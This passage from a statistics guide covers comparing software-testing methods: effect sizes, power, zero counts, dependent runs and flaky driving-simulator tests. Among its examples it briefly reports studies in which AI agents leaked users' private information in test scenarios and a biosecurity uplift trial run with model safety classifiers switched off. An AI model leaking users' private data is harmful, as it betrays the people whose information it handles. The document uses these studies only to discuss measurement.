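Arcuri and Briand prefer the U-test to the better-known *t-test*, which compares averages, partly because the results of randomized testing are often far from normally distributed. The two tests can also favour different methods. If A finds 100 violations in one run out of ten and none in the others, while B finds one in every run, A has the higher average, ten against one. But B does better in 90% of head-to-head comparisons, so the U-test, which compares ranks, favours B. B is also the better choice for a team that needs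 to know whether the software has any fault at all.

### Ratios to zero

A significant p-value doesn't show how much better a method is, because even a trivial difference becomes significant with enough runs. Arcuri and Briand therefore want every comparison to include a standardised *effect size*, a measure of how large the difference is that readers can compare across studies. None of the 16 papers they reviewed gave one for the algorithms it tested, and only five used statistical tests. Their guide won its conference's Most Influential Paper award ten years after it appeared.

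We can't calculate from these results how many times as often A succeeds as B, because that would mean dividing A's rate of 30% by B's observed rate of zero. The *odds ratio* has the same problem. A method's odds are its successes divided by its failures, so A's odds are 3/7, B's are 0/10, and their ratio is undefined.

Arcuri and Briand avoid this by adding a positive constant ρ to each count. If A succeeds in a runs out of n and B in b, their odds ratio is

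ψ = [(a + ρ) / (n − a + ρ)] / [(b + ρ) / (n − b + ρ)]

They suggest a constant of 0.5 as an example but allow any positive value. In the running example, a constant of 0.5 gives (3.5/7.5) / (0.5/10.5), or 9.8, and a constant of 0.1 gives 44.

| Result | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 against 0 of 10 | 44 | 9.8 | 5.5 |
| 30 of 100 against 0 of 100 | 430 | 87 | 44 |

The corrected odds ratio depends largely on the constant added, and a researcher could make it as large as they liked by choosing a small enough constant. Agreeing on 0.5 would prevent this, but the ratio would still depend on the number of runs. In the table's second row, A has the same observed success rate as in the first and B again has no successes, yet the odds ratio at 0.5 rises from 9.8 to 87 because B now has 100 runs and the added half-success is a smaller share of them. The corrected ratio mixes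 the size of the difference with the size of the experiment, so it does not work as a standardised measure for comparing studies with different numbers of runs.

An exact interval for the odds ratio avoids the constant. Its lower limit is 0.44, the odds ratio at which, given three successes in total, A would have all three with a probability of 2.5%. It has no upper limit. A's odds of success could therefore be less than half of B's or any number of times higher. The interval is unsatisfyingly wide, but the data don't support a narrower one.

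Arcuri and Briand also suggest that the constant could be added to the table of counts used for Fisher's test. This is unnecessary, because the test handles a zero without any correction, and best avoided, because the test counts arrangements of whole runs and half a success has no meaning in it.

### The Vargha-Delaney measure

For results on a scale, Arcuri and Briand recommend the *Vargha-Delaney measure*, written Â₁₂. It estimates the chance that a randomly chosen run of A gives a higher result than a randomly chosen run of B, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 means neither method tends to give higher results, and 1 means A always does.

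The measure works with zeros and needs no added constant. In the example, A's run succeeds in 30% of pairs and B's never does, so A wins 30% of pairs and ties the other 70%. Counting each tie as half a win gives 0.30 + 0.35 = 0.65.

The same figure comes from the ranks, using the formula that Arcuri and Briand give:

Â₁₂ = (R₁/m − (m + 1)/2) / n

Here R₁ is the sum of the ranks of A's runs, m is the number of A's runs and n is the number of B's. The 17 unsuccessful runs each get rank 9, the average of ranks 1 to 17. The three successful runs each get rank 19, the average of ranks 18 to 20. A's ranks add up to 7 × 9 + 3 × 19 = 120, and the formula gives (12 − 5.5)/10 = 0.65.

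Ties make this number easy to misread. Arcuri and Briand explain that a value of 0.7 means A would give higher results 70% of the time, which is correct when ties are impossible. Here the value is 0.65, but A gives a higher result only 30% of the time.

When each run either succeeds or fails, Â₁₂ equals 0.5 plus half the difference in success rates, so it adds no information to that difference. It also stays close to 0.5 when successes are rare. A method that succeeds in 1% of runs scores 0.505 against one that succeeds in 0.01%, although it is 100 times as likely to find the fault in any given run. For results like these, the raw counts are more useful than either effect size. Arcuri and Briand ask researchers to always report them, so that readers can calculate whatever measure they prefer.

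### When neither method finds anything

Suppose that A also finds nothing, so both methods have no successes in ten runs. Fisher's test gives this *double-zero comparison* a p-value of 1, the highest possible, because with no successes to divide between the methods, only one arrangement is possible. Any two methods that both found nothing would get the same p-value, even if their true success rates differed greatly. If A's true success rate is 10% and B's is 1%, nearly a third of experiments with ten runs per method will end in a double zero.

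A result of two zeros contains no information about the ratio of the two success rates. Fay and Hunsberger note that, if both rates were small enough, two zeros could be very likely with a true ratio of 100 and just as likely with a true ratio of 1/100. They therefore set the p-value to 1 for every hypothesis about the ratio, so the confidence interval runs from zero to infinity.

Adding a constant hides this. With equal numbers of runs, the corrected odds ratio for a double zero is exactly 1, which looks like a finding of equality. With unequal numbers, the correction is more misleading because it favours the method with fewer runs. If A has no successes in ten runs and B has none in 30, using a constant of 0.5 with each method's own number of runs gives an odds ratio of 2.9 in A's favour.

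When both methods find no violations, the result still limits the difference between their rates, because the gap cannot exceed the higher rate and each zero puts an upper bound on its own method's rate. The melded interval for the difference between A and B runs from roughly −3.7/n_B to +3.7/n_A, where n_A and n_B are the numbers of runs. These are the same two-sided limits that apply to each zero on its own. With ten runs each, the interval allows a gap of up to 31 percentage points in either direction, and with 100 runs each, up to 3.6.

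Such a bound is enough if the testers would change methods only for a large improvement in the success rate. If they need an improvement of at least five percentage points, for example, finding no violations in 100 runs of each method is enough to show that neither method offers it on this software. But when violations are very rare, one method's success rate can be many times the other's even though the difference between them is small. Rates of one run in 1,000 and one in 100,000 differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point, well within the bound of 0.37 points from 1,000 runs each. The first method needs an average of 1,000 runs to find the fault and the second needs 100,000, which could make the second useless in practice.

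In the original example, A's successes also showed that there was a fault to find. When neither method finds a violation, there is no such evidence, so more runs on the same software would tighten the bound on the difference but might never show which method is better. Including a positive control at least guarantees that there is a fault to find.

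## Statistical power and how to read a non-significant comparison

A non-significant comparison means little without its power, which testers should ideally calculate before the first run.

### The power of ten runs each

Suppose method A's true success rate is 30% and method B's is 5%. The testers run each method ten times and apply Fisher's test at the 0.05 level. The power is the total probability of all the results that would be significant.

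| Successes for B | Chance of this | Successes A then needs | Chance of this | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.9% | 5 or more | 15.0% | 9.0% |
| 1 | 31.5% | 7 or more | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 7.5% | 8 or more | 0.2% | 0.01% |

The last column adds up to 9.3%, which is the power of the test. If many teams repeated this experiment, about nine in ten would miss the difference, even though A is six times as likely as B to find a violation in a given run. Boschloo's test raises the power to 23%, which is still poor. The most likely result is the one in the running example, three successes against none, and it is not significant under either test.

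### How many runs would be enough

Researchers usually aim for a power of 80%. A common approximation for the number of runs per method is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)] / (p_A − p_B)²

where p_A and p_B are the true success rates. The observed difference has to be 1.96 standard errors away from zero to be significant at the 0.05 level. If the true difference is another 0.84 standard errors beyond that line, chance will pull only 20% of results back below it.

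For rates of 30% and 5%, the part in square brackets is 0.21 + 0.0475 = 0.2575, and the squared difference is 0.0625. The formula gives 7.84 × 0.2575 / 0.0625 = 32.3, which rounds up to 33 runs per method. Fisher's test is stricter and requires 39 runs per method, based on an exact calculation like the one for ten runs.

| Runs per method | Power of Fisher's test | Chance that B finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
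| 10 | 9% | 60% |
| 20 | 45% | 36% |
| 30 | 63% | 21% |
| 39 | 81% | 14% |

Each run in the SimFusion experiment had a budget of 2.5 hours, so 39 runs of each method would take 195 hours, or about eight days on one machine. Many teams could manage that. But A's advantage here is very large, and detecting a smaller one takes many more runs. Telling 30% from 20%, for example, takes about 290 runs per method.

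### Why violations matter more than tests

When violations are rare, the number of tests is a poor guide to power. If both rates are small, 1 − p is close to 1 and drops out of the formula. Multiplying n by p_A + p_B then gives the total number of violations that the two methods should expect to find between them:

violations needed = 7.84 × [(r + 1) / (r − 1)]²

Here r is the ratio of A's rate to B's. The individual rates no longer appear in the formula, so detecting a doubling takes about 71 violations, whether they occur in thousands of tests or millions.

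| A's rate compared with B's | Violations needed in total | Tests per method if B's rate is 1 in 1,000 | Tests per method if B's rate is 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 71 | 23,500 | 2.35 million |
| 3 times | 31 | 7,800 | 780,000 |
| 5 times | 18 | 2,900 | 290,000 |
| 10 times | 12 | 1,100 | 110,000 |

The approximation is rough in the bottom rows, where the counts are small, and all the figures assume independent tests. Power depends mainly on the number of violations, so a campaign of 100,000 tests has low power if it produced only eight.

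A simulation by Huang, Wang and Zhu (2025), in *Do more observations bring more information in rare events?*, shows the same limit in a related problem, testing whether a measured quantity differs between rare events and ordinary cases. A driving tester might use such a test to check whether traffic is denser in scenarios that end in a violation. In the simulation, the quantity was on average a fifth of a standard deviation higher for events. With the number of events fixed at 100, power levelled off far below 100% as the total number of cases rose from 200 to 2,000. When half the cases were events at every sample size, power quickly approached 100% as the sample grew.

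The reason is that the comparison is between two averages, and adding ordinary cases doesn't make the average for the events more precise. With 100 events and n₀ ordinary cases, the variance of the difference is proportional to 1/100 + 1/n₀, so extra ordinary cases shrink only the second term. By the standard formula, power rises from 29% with 200 ordinary cases to 50% with 2,000, and cannot exceed 52% however many are added. Huang and colleagues use this by keeping every event and only a small sample of the ordinary cases, which saves computing time and loses almost no power.

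### The smallest difference a design can detect

The *minimum detectable effect* is the smallest true difference that an experiment can detect with a given number of runs and a given power, usually 80%. With ten runs per method and a true success rate of 5% for B, A's true rate would have to be 70%, a difference of 65 percentage points. A non-significant result from this design therefore provides little evidence about any smaller difference.

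Some recent studies of AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools, print this figure beside their null results. Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Outcome Monitors*, tested a program that warns an agent when a tool has returned suspicious data. The warnings helped agents complete more tasks. Several follow-up comparisons, in which the same tasks were attempted under two conditions, found no significant difference:

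| Comparison | Pairs of attempts | Observed difference (points) | Minimum detectable effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific warning or general one | 114 | −2.6 | 18 |
| Checking every result or not | 114 | +2.6 | 19 |
| Warnings on or off, with no faults present | 114 | 0.0 | 17 |
| Warnings on or off, with totals that don't add up | 50 | 0.0 | 23 |

The last column shows that the experiment could easily have missed a ten-point advantage for specific warnings over general ones. Without that column, a reader might conclude that specific warnings are no better. Panthi and Abdelfattah state that these null results do not show equivalence.

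A study that reports a minimum detectable effect should also state the assumptions behind it, because the figure depends on them. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested 15 agents on 117 scenarios designed to tempt them into sharing a user's private information. It reports a minimum detectable effect of 11.7 points, which matches the formula for comparing one agent with a known rate. When two agents are compared on 117 independent scenarios each, both rates are uncertain, and the minimum detectable effect rises to about 16 points. However, all the agents faced the same scenarios, so a paired analysis might detect smaller gaps.

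Once the data are collected, a confidence interval is usually more useful than the minimum detectable effect because it reflects the variation that occurred. For the comparison with no faults present, the planning simulation gave a minimum detectable effect of 17 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs only from −5.3 to +5.3 points. An interval that narrow corresponds to a minimum detectable effect of about 7.5 points. The simulation probably assumed that the two conditions would disagree on more tasks than they did.

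### A trial with nine successes

A randomised trial can be carefully controlled and take months, and still have very little statistical power. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether language models help novices with laboratory skills that could be misused. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience spent eight weeks working without guidance on tasks that model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could search the internet, and roughly half, chosen at random, could also use leading language models with their safety classifiers switched off.

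The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). A one-sided test, which checks only whether the models helped, gave a p-value of 0.76. These results could easily lead to a headline saying that language models gave novices no help.

But only nine people completed the core tasks. By the formula above, detecting a doubling takes about 71 successes, or 56 for a one-sided test. If 6.6% of people succeed with the internet alone, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the success rate with language models was at least about 20%. It had less than a 40% chance of detecting a doubling.

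The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that low completion limited the study's power. They conclude that the models "did not substantially increase" completion. That is reasonable if "substantially" means at least tripling it, but the main result can't rule out a doubling, which would also be substantial to someone assessing the risk of misuse.

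One of the individual tasks, growing cells, produced 95 successes. The success rate was 69% with language models and 55% without (p = 0.059). The number of participants was the same as for the main outcome, so this comparison was much more informative only because it had more successes.

### Power calculated after the result

Researchers who get a non-significant result sometimes calculate the power afterwards, using the observed difference as if it were the true one. In 2001, John Hoenig and Dennis Heisey explained why this *observed power* gives no information beyond the p-value.

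In a simple test based on the normal distribution, the p-value and the observed power both depend only on how many standard errors the observed difference is from zero. A p-value of exactly 0.05 gives an observed power of about 50%, because if the true difference were exactly at the threshold for significance, half of all repeats would fall on each side of it. A p-value of 0.21 gives 24%, and one of 0.01 gives 73%. Every non-significant result therefore has an observed power below about 50%, so calling a study underpowered on this basis only repeats that its result was not significant.

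Among non-significant results, higher observed power goes with a smaller p-value, which means more evidence of a difference. People may mistakenly treat higher observed power as better evidence that there is no difference.

The calculation is worse when a method has no observed successes, because it then assumes that the method can never succeed. In the running example, using the observed rates of 30% and 0% in Fisher's test gives a power of 15%, but ten failed runs are far from enough to show that B can never succeed. The 9% calculated earlier is different because its rates of 30% and 5% did not come from the data. A team can choose those rates in advance as the smallest advantage that would justify switching methods, and a power of 9% then means that the experiment will probably miss an advantage of that size.

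Goel and Gurevych provide a recent example of the problem. Besides minimum detectable effects, they report "retrospective power" above 99.7% for their four main comparisons. One compares two tests of the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the model read a text description of the user's apps, it leaked private information in 54 of the 99 scenarios it attempted. When it had to operate the apps itself, it leaked in 8 of 10. Fisher's test, treating these as independent samples, gives a p-value of about 0.2.

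The power figure is so high because the calculation appears to count all 50 planned scenarios, although the model produced scorable output in only ten. Goel and Gurevych warn readers about the small number of completed runs. The interval of 44% to 97% around eight out of ten shows this uncertainty far better than the power figure.

### What a claim of "no worse" requires

A team might want to show that a cheaper method is no worse than the one it uses now. A non-significant difference can't show this, since anyone could get one by doing very few runs. The team needs a *margin*, which is the largest loss it would accept, and a confidence interval that excludes any larger loss.

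Suppose B costs half as much as A, and the team would accept a success rate up to ten points lower. The interval for A's advantage in the running example runs from −11 to +65 points. B might therefore be 65 points worse, far beyond the ten-point margin, so the team can't claim that B's success rate is acceptable. A claim that two methods are equivalent requires the whole interval to lie within the margin on both sides of zero.

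The warning program in Panthi and Abdelfattah's study comes much closer. When no faults were present, agents completed 74 of 114 tasks with the program and 74 without it. The interval of ±5.3 points would support a claim of "no worse" with a margin of ten points, but not with a margin of five. The team has to choose the margin before seeing the interval, because afterwards it could pick six points just to support the claim. Although the average difference was zero, five tasks succeeded only with the program and five only without it, and the program may have caused some of the second five to fail.

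Showing that method B is not much worse than method A requires a large experiment. If both methods truly succeed in 30% of runs, an 80% chance of showing that B is at most ten points worse requires about 330 runs per method (7.84 × 0.42 / 0.10²). A margin of five points requires about 1,300.

### Testing many types of violation

Testers of a driving system may count collisions, red lights run, lane departures and many other types of violation separately. This raises the risk of a false alarm, just as comparing many methods does. With 20 independent types and ten runs per method, Fisher's test has up to a 23% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

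The Bonferroni adjustment would divide the threshold by 20, to 0.0025. A would then need eight successes out of ten against zero, which further reduces the power of an experiment that already has little. In 1990 the statistician Robert Tarone proposed a less severe version that works when counts are small. With ten runs per method, a violation type with four or fewer successes in total can't reach significance however they are split between the methods, so it can't produce a false alarm. If only four of the 20 types have more successes than that, the team can divide the threshold by four instead, and six successes against none are enough for significance.

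A simpler solution is to name one main outcome before the experiment and treat everything else as exploratory. Hong and colleagues registered completion of the core tasks as their main outcome, but one of their other results was significant. Among participants who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 80% of those with language models succeeded at growing cells, compared with 62.5% of those without (p = 0.025). The team had compared five outcomes in two sets of participants, so it would not be very surprising for one of the ten p-values to fall below 0.05 by chance. The result is weak evidence that language models help people grow cells, but it is a good reason to test the effect again.

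### Why significant results from small studies exaggerate

Low power also inflates the differences that reach significance. In the ten-run design, a gap must be at least 50 points to be significant under Fisher's test. If the true rates are 30% and 5%, the true gap is 25 points, so every significant gap is at least double the true one. With these rates, the average significant gap is 54 points. Journals or companies that consider only significant results will systematically overestimate how much better the new method is.

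This also means that a repeat of a significant result will often look weaker. In one experiment, Panthi and Abdelfattah attached a warning to every tool result, and the number of tasks completed by an agent using DeepSeek V4 Flash rose from 12 to 20 out of 57, a gain of 14 percentage points (p = 0.039). When they ran the same 57 tasks again, the number rose only from 17 to 19, a gain of 3.5 points (p = 0.77). With the larger model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the gain was 21 points in the first experiment (p = 0.004) and the same in the repeat. One pair of experiments can't prove that the first Flash result was exaggerated, but a smaller gain in the repeat is what we should expect when a small study only just reaches significance.

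### How many runs researchers actually use

Reviews of published studies have repeatedly found that they used too few runs. In Arcuri and Briand's review of 16 papers from 2009, only six used 30 runs or more. They recommend at least 1,000 runs of each method on each program, or an explanation of why that was impossible. This is easy when a run takes seconds, but at 2.5 hours a run, comparing two methods on one program would take 5,000 hours. Arcuri and Briand accept that time-consuming system tests are an exception. They also ask researchers who make fewer runs to report the total computing time, so that readers can tell whether time was really the obstacle.

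Fuzzing research had similar problems. Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, examined 32 papers and found that 17 did not mention how many runs they had made, which probably meant one. To show why this matters, they compared AFL, a popular fuzzer, with an extension called AFLFast. On one program, a single run of AFL found about 1,200 crashing inputs and a single run of AFLFast found about 800. Over 30 runs, the medians were about 400 for AFL and 1,250 for AFLFast, so the single runs had given the wrong ranking. On another program, the medians were 51 and 39 crashes, and even 30 runs of 24 hours each were not enough to show a significant difference.

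Klees and colleagues recommended multiple runs and statistical tests, but practice changed slowly. None of the fuzzing studies listed in *My Fuzzer Beats Them All!* (2021) had used 30 runs. In *SoK* (2024), Schloegel, Bars and colleagues reviewed 150 fuzzing papers from 2018 to 2023 and reported between three and 20 runs in practice. They noted that a statistical test makes little sense with so few runs and that researchers often skip it.

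Single runs are also common in evaluations of AI agents. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 programming problems. An agent's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent and its settings. Scores varied even at a temperature of zero, which is supposed to remove randomness from a model's choice of words.

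Bjarnason and colleagues recommend a power analysis to decide how many runs to make. To compare average scores, each agent needs 2 × 7.84 × σ² / d² runs, where σ is the standard deviation between runs and d is the difference to detect. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which is typical of their results, detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine runs of each agent. If the testers run each agent only once, two equally good agents will differ by at least two points about a third of the time.

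## What counts as one independent trial

Most of the calculations so far treat trials as independent, but the tests within one run of a search method depend on one another. A typical evolutionary search starts with some random scenarios, keeps those in which the car came closest to a violation, and changes them slightly to make the next generation. If an early scenario happens to lie near a fault, many later ones will be variations on it, and the run may end with 100 nearly identical violations; otherwise, it may end with none.

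Suppose methods A and B each make six runs of 600 tests on the same software. One of A's runs finds 40 violations, while A's other five runs and all six of B's find none. If each test counts as a trial, Fisher's exact test compares 40 violations in 3,600 with none in 3,600 and gives a p-value of about two in a trillion. If each run counts as a trial, it compares one success in six with none in six and gives a p-value of 1. The second p-value is the right one for judging the method, because A had only six separate chances of a lucky start and got one.

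Random sampling doesn't have this problem, because it draws each test separately.

### The design effect

Reducing each run to a success or a failure discards some information. Survey statisticians also work with dependent observations when they interview several people in each household, and they calculate how many independent responses would give the same information.

Score each test 1 if it ends in a violation and 0 if it doesn't, and call the average violation rate p. The variance of one score is p(1 − p). If the scores of any two tests in the same run have a correlation of ρ, a run of m tests has a total with variance

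mp(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The part before the brackets is the variance that independent tests would have. The part in brackets is the *design effect*, and dividing the total number of tests by it gives the *effective sample size*. For six runs of 600 tests with a correlation of 0.01, the design effect is 1 + 599 × 0.01 = 6.99. The 3,600 tests therefore carry about as much information as 515 independent ones.

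| Correlation within a run | Effective sample size | Upper bound after no violations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,600 | 0.083% |
| 0.001 | 2,251 | 0.13% |
| 0.01 | 515 | 0.58% |
| 0.1 | 59 | 4.9% |
| 1 | 6 | 39% |

The last column applies the exact form of the rule of three to the effective sample size. Even a correlation of 0.01 can reflect large relative differences between runs. If the average violation rate is 1%, a correlation of 0.01 means the rates of individual runs have a standard deviation of about one percentage point, as large as the average.

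Longer runs hardly help, because the effective sample size approaches the number of runs divided by ρ as m grows. Six runs with a correlation of 0.01 can therefore never count as more than 600 independent tests. The same 3,600 tests divided into 60 runs of 60 would count as about 2,260 if the correlation stayed the same.

However, a shorter run may lead to different conclusions about a search method. When Klees and colleagues ran two fuzzers on an image-conversion program, AFL had found no crashes after 13 hours and AFLFast had found nearly 40. After 24 hours, AFL had found 39 and AFLFast 52. Testers should therefore choose the run length they want to draw conclusions about, then spend any spare budget on more runs of that length.

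### Why the effective sample size is approximate

The formula assumes that every pair of tests in a run is equally correlated, but in an evolutionary search, neighbouring generations resemble each other more than distant ones do. Violations also often become more common as the search approaches a fault. Testers need a value for ρ as well. Six runs give only a poor estimate, and runs without violations give none, so testers have to take a value from earlier experiments or report the bound for several values.

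The design effect corrects only the variance. This limitation matters most for zeros, because the chance of finding nothing depends on exactly how the violation rate varies from run to run. A *beta-binomial model* describes this variation. Each run has its own rate, drawn from a beta distribution, Beta(*a*, *b*), and its tests fail independently at that rate. The average rate is *a*/(*a* + *b*), and the correlation ρ is 1/(*a* + *b* + 1), so a correlation of 0.01 means that *a* and *b* add up to 99.

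The model gives an upper bound of 0.26% for six runs of 600 tests each with no violations, less than half the 0.58% from the design effect. If instead some runs miss the fault completely and the rest all hit it at the same rate, the same correlation of 0.01 gives a bound of 0.64%. A team that has seen no violations can't tell which description is right, so it should report the bound under more than one.

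A *mixed model* is more flexible because it can handle runs of unequal length and several maps or software versions at once. The usual version is a logistic regression, which predicts the log of the odds of a violation and gives each run its own random shift. It still needs enough runs to estimate how large the shifts are, and standard fitting fails when one method found no violations, because the log of zero odds is minus infinity. For small experiments, it is usually better to reduce each run to one value, such as whether it succeeded or how many violations it found, and compare those values.

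### Many violations with one cause

Even a correct comparison of violations per run can mislead if most of the violations are duplicates. Fuzzing researchers have long tried to remove duplicate crashes automatically. One popular rule treats two crashes as different if the inputs that caused them exercised different parts of the code. Another compares crashes by *stack hash*, a fingerprint of the functions that were active when the program crashed.

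Klees and colleagues checked both rules against the repair history of a small tool called cxxfilt. They fuzzed an old version, then applied every later patch and grouped the crashes that each patch fixed. The code-coverage rule had labelled 57,142 crashing inputs as unique, but nine patches fixed them all. Stack hashes overcounted less. A bug that produced about 500 "unique" crashes in a run under the coverage rule produced about 46 stack hashes. But stack hashes also merged crashes that had different causes. About 16% of the hashes from one bug also appeared among the crashes of another, and in five cases this would have hidden the only evidence of a separate bug.

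The choice of rule also affected the comparison of fuzzers. AFLFast found many more "unique" crashes than AFL but was only slightly more likely to find more distinct bugs in a given run.

In vehicle testing, violations can be grouped by the safety requirement broken, the manoeuvre that preceded them, or the underlying fault. Suppose method A finds 90 collisions, all after another car cut in, while method B finds 20, of which 12 happen after another car cut in, five during lane changes and three during left turns. A is ahead on the raw count. Grouping by requirement gives a tie at one each, since every violation is a collision. Grouping by manoeuvre puts B ahead by three to one. If a single error in predicting other cars' movements caused all 110 collisions, both methods found the same fault, and grouping by fault also gives a tie.

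Grouping by fault is the most meaningful but takes the most work, because someone has to fix the software and repeat the failing tests. It is even harder when one neural network does all the driving, because retraining it to remove one failure can change its behaviour in other situations.

Behaviour is easier to compare automatically. *BehAVExplor* (Cheng, Zhou and Xie, 2023) divides each drive into short stretches, clusters stretches with similar movements, and describes the drive as a sequence of clusters. Its search favours scenarios whose sequences are unlike earlier ones. The paper reports total and unique violations separately, so readers can see how much of an advantage comes from repeated violations. On average, the method found 61.8% more violations than the comparison methods and 7.2 more unique violations than the best of them.

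A grouping rule can also favour one method. If a method uses a similarity measure to search for new behaviour, counting its unique violations with the same measure will inflate its total. Testers should choose a rule that neither method was built around, and do so before they see the counts.

### When the same scenario passes and fails

A *flaky* test passes on one run and fails on another, with the same scenario and software. In a driving simulator, small differences in timing or rounding can grow until one run ends in a crash and the next doesn't. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) distinguishes flakiness from disagreement between simulators, which a later section covers.

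Flakiness rates vary widely. For *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin ran each scenario ten times. In CARLA, a detailed simulator that many researchers use, 96 of 220 scenarios (43.6%) gave varying results, compared with 3 of 1,000 (0.3%) in MetaDrive, a lighter simulator. The driving software and scenarios also differed, so the simulators may not explain the whole gap. The team counted any change in the number of violations as flakiness, so a scenario that failed every time, sometimes with one collision and sometimes with two, was also classed as flaky.

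In *DeFT*, Huai, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often the violations that testing methods report recur when the same scenario is simulated again. They took 658 scenarios in which eight methods had made Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, collide with something, and simulated each one nine more times. Each round of repeats reproduced 86% to 91% of the collisions, but only 471 (71.6%) happened every time. In one scenario, the car avoided the collision in 16 of 20 simulations.

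Flakiness can also produce a zero. *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) used random sampling to test whether a driving system called Pylot stayed in its lane. It found no failures in 1,000 scenarios executed once each, but in a set of 1,000 executed ten times each, 12 scenarios failed at least once. Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.0005 for that difference, although both sets came from the same random sampling method and differed in the number of executions per scenario.

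Two methods being compared should run each scenario the same number of times and use the same rule to decide whether it counts as a violation. For example, if a scenario has a 20% chance of failing each time and is run ten times, it has an 89% chance of counting as a violation when one failure is enough, but less than a 1% chance when most of the runs have to fail.

Discarding flaky failures is usually a mistake. Amini and colleagues watched recordings of 40 flaky scenarios and found physically impossible events in only one, where the street vanished from under the car. The other 39 showed unstable control or small differences in ordinary driving, either of which could point to a real fault.

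The recommended number of repeats depends on the purpose of the test. Osikowicz and colleagues suggest executing at least 30 scenarios ten times each before the main experiment, which takes 25 hours if each execution takes five minutes. For comparing two methods, they recommend ideally executing every generated scenario ten times, in addition to repeating the runs. Ten executions are enough to reveal common flakiness, but a scenario that passes all ten could still fail up to 26% of the time.

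*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) uses 30 executions by default to decide whether a shortened version of a failing test still fails in the same way. If all 30 pass, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 9.5%. *Software Testing Meets Bayesian Workflow* (2026), which covers programs that do statistical calculations, uses 200 executions per test, and the bound after 200 passes is 1.5%.

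These bounds apply only to the conditions under which the trials were repeated. In *Evaluating Shaker for Flaky Test Detection in Python Projects* (2026), 100 re-executions on different hardware revealed flaky behaviour in only 49 of 137 ordinary software tests that earlier research had labelled flaky.

Re-executing a scenario also shouldn't count as a new independent test. If two executions of the same scenario have a correlation of 0.8, then running 100 scenarios ten times each gives a design effect of 8.2, and the 1,000 executions are worth about 122 independent tests. A team that wants to know how often the system fails should spend its time on new scenarios. Re-executions are useful for measuring how reliably a particular scenario causes a violation.

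### Runs that share a starting point

Many searches start from scenarios or files that the testers supply, called *seeds*, and the choice of seeds can decide the result. Klees and colleagues found that AFLFast produced more than 1,000 crashes in one program when it started from an empty file, but 24 when it started from a small non-empty file. AFL produced 23 from the same non-empty file.

Giving both methods the same starting scenarios removes this source of unfairness, but it also pairs the runs, since an easier start helps both methods. Fisher's test ignores this pairing, so it can miss a real difference.

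Suppose testers run methods A and B once from each of 20 starting scenarios. A succeeds from 12 of them and B from six, all among those 12. Fisher's test compares 12 out of 20 with 6 out of 20 and gives a p-value of 0.11. *McNemar's test* uses only the pairs in which one method succeeded and the other didn't. A succeeded in all six of these pairs. If the methods were equally good, each of these pairs would be equally likely to favor A or B, so the two-sided p-value is 2 × ½^6, or 0.031.

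Panthi and Abdelfattah's first result with the smaller model shows the same effect in real data. The model completed 12 of 57 tasks without warnings and 20 with them. Treating the two sets of results as separate samples gives a p-value of about 0.15. The reported 0.039 is what an exact McNemar's test gives if ten tasks succeeded only with the warnings and two only without them.

Pairing the runs doesn't help when one method found nothing. Each of A's successes is then in a pair where only A succeeded, and an exact paired test gives a p-value of 0.0625 for five successes against none, however many pairs there are. With ten runs per method, Fisher's test gives 0.033 for the same counts.

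The *Wilcoxon signed-rank test* is the paired equivalent of the Mann-Whitney test for comparing violations per run. It ranks the within-pair differences by size and needs at least six pairs to reach a two-sided p-value below 0.05.

Reusing a starting scenario also limits what a result covers. Thirty runs from one scenario show how a method performs from that scenario, but may not show how it performs from others. If testers make six runs from each of five scenarios, they have five independent trials for a claim about new scenarios.

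The word "seed" can also mean the number that fixes a program's random choices. Repeating a run with the same seed in a deterministic simulator produces the same result, so 30 such repeats count as one independent trial.

### Matching the denominator to the claim

| Claim | What to count as one trial |
|---|---|
| How often the system fails in use | A test drawn independently from the operational profile |
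| How often a method finds a violation within its budget | A run from a fresh start |
| How many different faults a method finds | A run, scored by its number of distinct faults |
| Which of two methods does better from shared starting scenarios | A starting scenario, with the results of both methods |
| How reliably one scenario causes a violation | An execution of that scenario |
| How common flaky scenarios are | A scenario, with the same number of executions for each |
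| Whether a method does better across different software | A system under test |

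## Measurements that say more than a count of violations

Recording a run only as a success or a failure discards how long it took to find a violation and how close an unsuccessful run came to one. Testers can often recover that information without extra testing. They can also test a method on known faults or combine small experiments.

### Time to the first violation

A run that uses up its budget without finding a violation is a *censored run*. Its time to the first violation is unknown, except that it is longer than the budget.

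Suppose methods A and B each make ten runs of up to ten hours each. A finds a violation in six runs, after 2, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 9 hours. B finds a violation in two runs, after 1 and 3 hours. The average time to a violation depends heavily on how the testers treat the censored runs, which ended without a violation.

| Treatment of censored runs | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 5.5 hours | 2 hours |
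| Enter ten hours for each | 7.3 hours | 8.4 hours |
| Divide total running time by number of violations | 12.2 hours | 42 hours |

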